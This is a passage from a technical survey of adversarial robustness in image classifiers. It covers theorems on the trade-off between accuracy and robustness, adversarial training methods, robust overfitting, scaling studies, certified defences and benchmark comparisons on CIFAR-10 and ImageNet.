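A finite sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though Yang and colleagues point out that its classes are not separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. By a rough calculation, in a sample of 60,000 examples with d = 3,072, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart, some 35 times the attack budget 2η of about 0.11. The distance is so large because two examples from different classes differ in thousands of independent noisy values, and at least one of those differences is almost certain to be large. Yet on new examples from this distribution,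 no classifier with 99% accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

Separation therefore rules out a conflict between accuracy and robustness on a fixed set of images that a classifier can memorise, but not on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They extend the result from the datasets to the distribution by assuming that the collected images are representative of all those that could occur.

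### Robustness can need more data

Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, learning it can take many more examples than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two Gaussian classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) restate and extend the results in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. Each input is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where y is the class label, +1 or −1, and θ is a d-dimensional vector of length √d. For simplicity, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

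One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% standard error. But under an ℓ∞ attack, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing unless it has more than roughly ε²√d/log d labelled examples.

1. Multiply the single example by its label and use the result as the weights. Each weight is then the correct +1 or −1 plus noise of size σ. On a new example, the correct parts add up to a score of about d, while the noise has random signs and mostly cancels.
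2. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise does not cancel in this sum, which is about 0.8σd when σ is large. The attack therefore succeeds once 0.8εσ exceeds 1.
3. Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To resist the attack, this has to fall to about 1/ε, so n must be of order ε²σ². When σ is of order d^(1/4), that is ε²√d.

With unlimited data, the weights equal θ, and an attack with ε = ½ lowers the score only from d to d/2. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the trade-off then disappears. The theorem explains why robust accuracy can be low when standard accuracy is high, but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

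Raghunathan and colleagues built an artificial problem called Staircase, in which adversarial training overfits. A small regression problem shows how extra training examples can do harm even when their labels are correct. Suppose each input contains two numbers, a and b, and the quantity to predict equals a, so b is irrelevant. Over the whole population, a has variance 1, b has variance 10, and the two are uncorrelated. The training set is too small to determine the weight on either number, and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit it.

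At first the learner gives both numbers zero weight, and its mean squared error is 1. It then gets a perturbed example with a = 1, b = 1 and the correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are ½ and ½, which raise the error to (½)² × 1 + (½)² × 10 = 2.75, almost three times as large. The true weights, 1 and 0, also fit the new example perfectly, so robustness and accuracy don't conflict here. The error rises because the learner has too little data to tell the true weights from the harmful ones.

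Unlabelled inputs can help reduce the error because they show that b varies much more than a. Among the weights that fit the new example, the learner can choose those that least change its earlier predictions on the unlabelled inputs. These weights are 10/11 for a and 1/11 for b, and they reduce the error to 0.09. Robust self-training applies a similar idea to images. A standard classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second classifier then trains on these and the original images to be both accurate and robust.

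Zhai and colleagues give a more general reason why unlabelled images help. A classifier's robust error is at most its standard error plus the chance that an attack changes its prediction. Checking for a change doesn't require a label, so unlabelled images can be used to reduce that part of the error. For the Gaussian classes, they proved that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to d are enough for 1% robust error at budgets up to ½. The unlabelled points spread out most along the direction of θ, and the labelled point shows which end belongs to which class. This takes more examples in total than learning from labelled data, since d is much larger than √d, but only one needs a label.

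The approach also works on photographs. According to Zhai and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues added unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection to CIFAR-10 and improved on the best robustness achieved at the time. Carmon and colleagues obtained similar results. Generated images have since served the same purpose.

### A cost that unlimited data cannot remove

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data. It studies transformers that receive labelled examples of a new task in their prompt, followed by an input to classify, and adapt to the task without changing their parameters. Each task has two Gaussian classes with means at μ and −μ, rotated at random, and the attacker changes only the input to be classified.

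Suppose the class means in these data differ by 2μᵢ along direction i, where the variance is λᵢ. The classifier with the highest standard accuracy gives this direction a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The one with the highest robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack gives it μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an attack and grows with its budget. Adding τ reduces the weight by the largest factor where the variance is small, so the robust classifier relies less on small but consistent differences between the classes.

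If all the directions that separate the classes have the same variance, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and no prediction changes. If the variances differ, so do the factors, and the two classifiers are different. In Kumano's theorem, data have more than one relevant dimension only if these variances differ, so data with a hundred equally noisy directions count as having one.

An example with two directions shows how much accuracy a robust classifier can lose. The first direction has μ = 1 and variance 1, and the second has μ = 0.3 and variance 0.01. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, τ is about 0.68.

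| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best for standard accuracy | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 88.8% | 72.5% |

Kumano proved that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially trained on enough tasks, approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks. When more than one dimension is relevant, standard training can't reach that accuracy, even with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples in the prompt. Adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy in that limit. Because the robust formula is optimal among all classifiers, this loss comes from the distribution rather than the transformer. The loss in the model of Tsipras and colleagues also comes from the distribution, but their model includes a feature that is wrong for some examples, and Kumano's does not.

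Robust prediction also needs more examples in the prompt. To come equally close to the best possible accuracy, standard prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs on the order of √d, which matches the earlier result on training data.

Kumano also trained transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of classes from real image datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. These networks had limited training data, so we can't conclude from these experiments that the loss of accuracy on photographs has the same cause as in the theorem.

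### What the model class can and cannot do

A restricted model class can create a conflict that the distribution doesn't impose. Nakkiran constructed a problem on which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, for some positive number γ.

As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error must approach one. Nakkiran concluded that robustness may be at odds with simplicity rather than accuracy, since a more complex classifier could be both robust and accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse data are another example, because no linear classifier can be robust on them.

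Handwritten digits may offer a real example. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 used only the strongly correlated ones. On the training digits, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05%. (The reported figures for test digits can't all be right, because they show the adversarially trained classifier doing better under attack than without one.) When they trained a more flexible classifier, a small convolutional network, on the harder task of telling all ten digits apart, the same budget lowered test accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.99%.

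Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allowed a classifier to draw any boundary between two classes and compared the most accurate boundary with the most robust one. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The proof assumes that the class probabilities vary smoothly and that one class becomes clearly more likely with distance from the boundary.

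This statement concerns distance, which Morris and colleagues call geometric accuracy, but it also limits the loss of standard accuracy. The two classifiers disagree only in a thin band where both classes are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one adds few errors. For a smooth boundary, the band's width and the difference between the class probabilities are both of order ε, so the extra error is of order ε².

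Morris and colleagues contrast their result with that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they mistakenly describe as a theorem about linear classifiers, though the proof above covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the strong feature of Tsipras and colleagues takes only two values and so doesn't meet the smoothness condition. The constants in the newer theorem also depend on the distribution, and the theorem guarantees a small loss of accuracy only when ε is small enough to outweigh them. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy and robustness is also mild when ε is small, and it becomes severe at ε = 2η.

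Nobody knows these constants for photographs, so we can't use the theorem to judge whether a budget of 8/255 is small. Its version for finite training sets is even less practical, because the number of examples it requires grows as (1/ε) raised to the power Cd, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits even when C is 1.5.

### Which causes operate on real images?

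None of these theorems establishes why robust classifiers are less accurate on photographs. All but the separation theorem assume distributions that nobody has shown photographs to follow. The separation theorem requires only a distance between classes, but it guarantees nothing about learning. Experiments provide some indirect evidence about the cause.

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of unmodified CIFAR-10 training images correctly and about 93% of them under attack. The network could therefore represent a function that was accurate and fairly robust on the 50,000 training images, and training could find it. This is evidence against the model class being the main limit on CIFAR-10. On test images, the figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%, so the main difficulty is making robustness carry over to new images.

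Either a shortage of data or a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution would explain this gap. A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is well separated, so a flexible network could also fit it robustly and then fail on new examples.

Changing the training method can recover some of the accuracy lost in robust training. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, they compared standard training with a version of robust self-training that used only labelled images. With dropout, the gap in standard accuracy shrank from 3.5 to 1.5 points, and robust accuracy rose from 51.4% to 55.2%. The data distribution was the same, so at least 2 points of the original gap were avoidable. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the most accurate of the robust networks still trailed standard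 training by more than 7 points.

Tsipras and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training did worse relative to standard training as the number of images grew. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation for the lower accuracy, the gap should have shrunk. With few images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked images worked as extra training data. This benefit faded with more images, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered accuracy. The results fit the idea that standard training needs a good deal of data to use faint patterns, and that robust classifiers don't get that gain. But the gap might still shrink with far more images than these datasets contain.

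To prove that the distribution is responsible for the lower accuracy, someone would have to show that every robust classifier makes more errors on new photographs than the best standard one. According to Yang and colleagues, other researchers have estimated the lowest robust error that any classifier could have, using optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching the images of one class with those of another. The estimate for standard datasets was zero at the usual perturbation budgets. But it comes from finite sets of well-separated images, so it would also be zero for such a set drawn from a distribution on which robustness and accuracy are certain to conflict.

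## How does adversarial training suppress non-robust features?

Adversarial training fits a network to attacked images instead of the originals. A pattern helps the network only if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change within the budget, so training gives little weight to patterns that an attacker can reverse. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a min-max objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x+δ), y) ].

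Here θ stands for the network's weights and f_θ(x+δ) for its output on the changed image. The attacker picks a change δ within the budget to raise the loss L, and training adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed images.

### One training step

Nobody can compute the attacker's maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical attack settings for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With those settings, one step of plain adversarial training goes as follows.

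1. Take a batch of 1,024 images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image to raise its loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with their correct labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Throw the attacked images away, and attack the next batch using the updated weights.

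Adversarial training suppresses non-robust features by keeping the correct labels on perturbed images. When a faint frog pattern is added to a dog image, the label remains "dog", so a network that relies on the pattern gets a high loss. In Ilyas and colleagues' random-target set, images with the same pattern were labelled "frog", so a new network learned to use it.

A training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Attacking with a single large step takes less, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with one-step attacks at 12/255 had 80.23% standard accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A network can learn to withstand the particular change that one step produces and still rely on features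 that other changes reverse. A modified one-step method reached 32.13% robust accuracy, though its standard accuracy was nine points lower.

### Why a reversible feature stops reducing the loss

The simplest loss in Ilyas and colleagues' framework is minus the average of y times the classifier's weighted sum of features. The earlier linear feature has usefulness 0.3, and an attacker can shift it by 0.4 at ε = 0.1. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight w, it adds −0.3w to the standard loss. Standard training keeps raising w because a larger weight lowers that loss.

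Under attack, the same feature adds 0.1w to the loss, so a larger positive weight now raises the loss. A negative weight is worse, because the attacker would push the feature the other way and the loss would rise by 0.7 per unit of weight. The best weight is therefore zero. A feature with usefulness 0.5 and the same sensitivity would still lower the loss under attack, but only by 0.1 per unit of weight.

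This assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget on every feature at once. That is true under an ℓ∞ budget if the features are made from separate pixels, because changing one pixel doesn't limit how much the others can change. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker has to divide the budget among the features and uses little of it on a feature with a small weight, so adversarial training may shrink that weight without removing it.

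### The effect in two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the ℓ2 case for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, the matrix form of the mean-over-variance weights in Kumano's model.

They proved that adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces the covariance with

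Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix (variance 1 in every direction, no correlations). The number λ depends on the budget. For a tiny budget 1/λ is close to zero, and the formula gives back Σ. As the budget grows, the covariance blends with the identity, so the weights shrink most where the variance is small, as they do in Kumano's formula. (The theorem holds up to some maximum budget, for a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.)

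Suppose the class mean is (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can imitate robust training by adding 0.25 to each variance. The theorem's exact formula is different but can give similar variances. With 1/λ = 0.2, it gives 1.37 and 0.25, compared with 1.25 and 0.26 here.

| | Standard classifier | Blended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 20) | (0.8, 0.77) |
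| Average score for the correct class | 5 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.24 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Score lost to an ℓ2 attack of 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy under that attack | 32.6% | 78.0% |

The second coordinate is the non-robust feature. On its own it gives the correct label 97.7% of the time, because its mean of 0.2 is two standard deviations from zero. But an attack of 0.3 can push a typical example past zero and reverse the prediction. The first coordinate gives the correct label only 84.1% of the time but is much harder to reverse.

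The attack reduces each classifier's margin by 0.3 times the length of its weight vector. That length is 20 for the standard classifier, almost all of it from the second coordinate, and 1.1 for the blended one. The blended classifier still makes some use of the second coordinate. If it ignored that coordinate, its accuracy would fall to 84.1% on clean inputs and 75.8% under attack. "Suppress" therefore describes the effect better than "remove", at least for ℓ2 attacks.

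Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the data's. Under the attacker's budget, a move of 0.2 counts the same in every direction. Relative to the spread of the data, that move is two standard deviations along the second axis but only a fifth of one along the first. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when every direction has the same variance. The larger the budget, the more robust training favors the attacker's measure over the data's.

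A deep network has no single covariance matrix to inspect for this blending, but there is some indirect evidence of a similar effect. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 brought a network's internal features for an image and its attacked copy closer together, but made the features of different images less varied. The adversarially trained networks also responded less to high-frequency detail, where Goh found the brittle directions in CIFAR-10.

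### TRADES separates accuracy from stability

Plain adversarial training asks for a correct answer on the attacked image and never shows the network the original. TRADES, the variant that Mouton and colleagues used on biomedical images, splits the objective into an accuracy term and a stability term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x+δ)).

D measures how much the class probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original. This stability term does not use the label, so it penalises any feature that a small change to the image can alter, even a useful one. A feature keeps its weight only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh that penalty.

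The number β sets how much weight the objective gives to stable outputs relative to standard accuracy. At β = 0 the objective is standard training. If β were enormous, the network would do best to give the same output for every image, which is perfectly stable but useless. Raising β usually lowers standard accuracy and, up to a point, raises robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% by β = 6. WideResNets did best with β = 5 in earlier work, so engineers have to tune β for each design.

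### Robust overfitting

Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall while the training loss keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In standard training on CIFAR-10, test accuracy barely drops at the same stage.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) attributes the problem to a minority of hard training images, identified by how often the network misclassifies them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, a CIFAR-10 network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images then fell rapidly. Its accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change.

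They also trained networks on each group alone. With standard training, the hard images were nearly as useful as the easy ones, but with adversarial training, the networks learned almost nothing from the hard images.

| Training images | Standard training: accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
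| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Lee and colleagues infer that hard images contain non-robust features and accidental details that a network can memorise, but no robust features. In a related test, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network that had never seen them classified almost none correctly. The inference may be too strong, because a hard image could contain unusual robust features, such as those of a dog seen from a rare angle, that no network could learn from so few examples. Either way, adversarial training stops the network from relying on the faint patterns that would normally let it fit such an image, so it mainly has to memorise the image instead.

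Leaving out the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images and soften their labels. Ordinary label smoothing replaces "certainly a dog" with, say, "90% dog" and spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. Their method smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so the easiest image keeps its full label. On CIFAR-10, this gave 54.03% robust accuracy and 87.13% standard accuracy, while smoothing every label equally gave 51.99% robust accuracy.

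On SVHN, the house-number set, their method raised robust accuracy by almost 24 points under PGD but by only 7 under a stronger adaptive attack, from 35.20% to 42.01%. Most of the gain under PGD therefore came from making PGD less effective. The improvement also shrinks to about half a point on CIFAR-10 when the method is added to stronger forms of adversarial training.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined the effect of this by splitting the error on unmodified test images into variance and bias. Variance is the part caused by predictions that change when the network trains on a different sample of images. Bias is the error left after averaging such predictions. Bias made up most of the error and rose steadily with the training budget. Early stopping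 lowered the variance but slightly raised the bias. Additional unlabelled images and pretrained networks reduced the bias.

### More images and larger networks

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from that direction. The table gives milestones from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

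| Presented | Main change | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from better diffusion models | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
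| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks grew along with the datasets, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. Wu, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of generated images by training one vision transformer on different mixtures of original and generated images. Its standard accuracy rose from 77.16% with only the original CIFAR-10 images to 94.41% with only generated images, and its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% to 73.56%. The best mixture for robustness contained 90% generated images.

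A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs can still produce an almost endless supply of varied examples, which makes it much harder for a classifier to memorise individual images. Huang and colleagues also point out that generated images tend to be easier to classify than real ones. If so, a generated dataset may contain fewer of the hard images that Lee and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

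Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a scaling law of the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. More parameters and more images shrink the first two terms, but E remains however large the network and the dataset become. Better generated images lower both B and E.

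The law showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With about the same computation as the 2023 record, a network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more images, scored 71.59%. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached the 73.71% in the table. But the law predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect data. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

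To find out why there should be a ceiling on robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming the participants would have recognised the other 7,371, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images shown to be invalid because the picture no longer fitted its label. For 39% of those, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

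The only participants were three members of the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them, so the agreement at 90% could be partly luck. The invalid images matter more for the theory because they mean that an attack on a robust network at 8/255 sometimes has to change features that people also use. No training method can suppress those features without making the classifier worse by human standards.

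### What followed the scaling study

The forecast that training would need an impractical amount of compute applied to WideResNets and the training methods of 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues reported better results in 2025 with vision transformers, which earlier researchers had thought unsuitable for small datasets. Their larger model reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, after training for 10,000 epochs on a mixture of real and generated images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% standard accuracy. A model of the same size trained for a fifth as long reached 72.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the length of training mattered as well as the design.

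These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack alone, and a specially designed attack could still lower them. One RobustBench entry added an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network to improve it and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. A further attack cut that to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

To remove noise from an image, a diffusion model has to form internal features that change little when the image is slightly corrupted. In 2026, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a classifier when its features for an attacked image are similar to those a frozen diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the original. This raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%, and its standard accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%, without using any generated images for training.

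The addition seems to restore some of the variety that adversarial training removes. The plain adversarially trained network needed 14 directions in its last features to keep 99% of its standard accuracy, compared with 42 for the aligned network. The benefit was smaller for models that already had plenty of generated images. A vision transformer improved from 71.31% to 72.03% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, a modern convolutional network improved from 54.34% to 56.42%.

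### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Few engineers can train on hundreds of millions of attacked images, but they can take a network that already recognises images well and briefly train it adversarially. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, studied how much of such a network has to change. They found that 5% of the weights in a pretrained vision transformer received 67.7% of the total adversarial gradient.

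The method runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then continues training only those and freezes the rest. It was compared with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. The results are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Method | Share of weights trained | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
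|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no adversarial training | – | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| All weights | 100% | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| LoRA | 5.5% | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 3.6% | 82.55% | 41.61% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, LoRA's robust accuracy collapsed to 4.89%, while sparse fine-tuning reached 14.34%, close to the 14.92% from training all the weights.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on which weights are chosen. When Wang and colleagues picked the 5% with the largest gradients on unmodified images, robust accuracy under PGD was 25.36%, compared with 44.41% for the adversarial choice. These results don't establish that reliance on non-robust features sits in a small, separable part of the network. Setting the chosen weights to zero in an adversarially trained network also cut standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they do much more than provide robustness. About half of the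 selection would also have changed if Wang and colleagues had repeated it later in training.

Sparse fine-tuning uses about 15% less peak memory than training all the weights. It saves no time, because each step still computes every gradient. A robust accuracy of about 42% is closer to the results of 2018 than to the current best.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

Adversarial training can't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed, whereas certified methods prove, for a given image, that no change within the allowed perturbation size can alter the prediction.

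One approach, interval bounds, passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network at once. If each input value lies within r of its centre, an output that sums the inputs with weights wᵢ lies within Σ|wᵢ|·r of its own centre. Repeating this at every layer gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead, which certified training pushes above zero. The bounds become very loose because they let every value take its worst setting independently, though no real image would produce all those settings at once. To get the limit above zero despite this, the network has to become insensitive to a lot of useful information.

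RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the proven lower bound is close to the true robust accuracy. But the network classified only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly. An adversarially trained network is far more accurate under every known attack, but its robustness is not proven.

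Randomised smoothing provides an ℓ2 guarantee for networks of any size. The network trains on images with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify an image, the network labels many noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If that label gets a share p of the votes, no ℓ2 change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, far less than the ℓ2 change of 1.7 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide the object. Each prediction also needs many passes through the network. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

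In the Gaussian model, training with noise suppresses non-robust features the same way the worked example did. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the variance in every direction and drowns out the small, regular difference in the second coordinate. Yu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, bias and variance followed the same pattern under randomised smoothing as under adversarial training. The pattern disappeared when they added the noise to the training images once and kept it fixed. A network can memorise fixed noise, much as it can find new brittle patterns in a filtered dataset.

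### Protection against one kind of change

The training objective only covers the changes the attacker is allowed to make. A feature can be robust to small changes in every pixel and still be easy to reverse with a larger change in a few. Huang and colleagues report that a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 kept 69.78% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of 0.5. The same design trained against those ℓ2 attacks kept 84.97%, according to Wu, Song and colleagues. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore gave some protection against ℓ2 attacks, but accuracy was about 15 points lower than with direct ℓ2 training.

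Protection against natural changes is just as uneven. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50s cope with variations in structure but not in colour. Wang and colleagues tested their vision transformer on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, without an attacker. The pretrained network classified 77.01% correctly, and adversarial training of all its weights reduced this to 69.58%. The adversarially trained network lost less accuracy to the corruptions, about 15 points compared with 19, but it started from a lower accuracy.

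## What do robust classifiers lose and gain in practice?

Replacing a standard classifier with a robust one usually leads to more mistakes on ordinary images. Most papers on adversarial training don't show how many more, because they compare new robust models only with older robust ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with standard models.

### The cost in standard accuracy

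Bunzel compared each robust model with the best standard model on a public leaderboard, with the best standard model published by the same year, and with a standard model of the same architecture. The table gives the average gaps in standard accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Best standard model | Best of the same year | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
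|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.92 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.70 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 29.40 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 17.76 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average robust model misclassifies about 12 or 13 of every 100 images, while its standard counterpart misclassifies about five. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, because Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related architecture instead.

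The 17.47-point gap for CIFAR-100 looks too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model in the comparison has 75.13% standard accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies 95.34% for its standard counterpart. Bunzel gives the same figure for that architecture on CIFAR-10. A similar WideResNet reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so a CIFAR-10 figure was probably used by mistake. The 13.96-point gap from exact matches is a better estimate, though it is based on ten models.

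Other choices make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. The ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, although better ones exist. Many of the robust CIFAR models trained on millions of generated images that their standard counterparts didn't use.

The averages also include early models that nobody would use today. On ImageNet, the mean standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The ten most robust models still trail the best standard model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The small certified network, at the other extreme, has 44.73% standard accuracy and loses 54.77 points, more than its entire robust accuracy.

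Bunzel names a model with 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust on CIFAR-10. It is the modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with an added operation that flattens small variations in each internal feature. A further attack cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) invited outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models, so that nobody could do well just by tuning a defence to AutoAttack. Such attacks also lowered the scores of the other two CIFAR entries that use the operation at 8/255. Each scored above its original network under AutoAttack but below it under the tailored attack.

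Bartoldson and colleagues' unaltered network ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network at the top. Wu, Song and colleagues' 2025 vision transformer is better on both measures but isn't on the leaderboard.

### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

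An engineer can recover some of the lost accuracy by running two classifiers side by side. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined a robust and a standard classifier that other people had already trained. The mixture gives each class i the probability

(1 − α)·pᵢ(standard) + α·pᵢ(robust),

where α is at least one half. Bai and colleagues first make the standard classifier put all its probability on its preferred class. The robust classifier can then overrule it only by favouring another class by more than (1 − α)/α.

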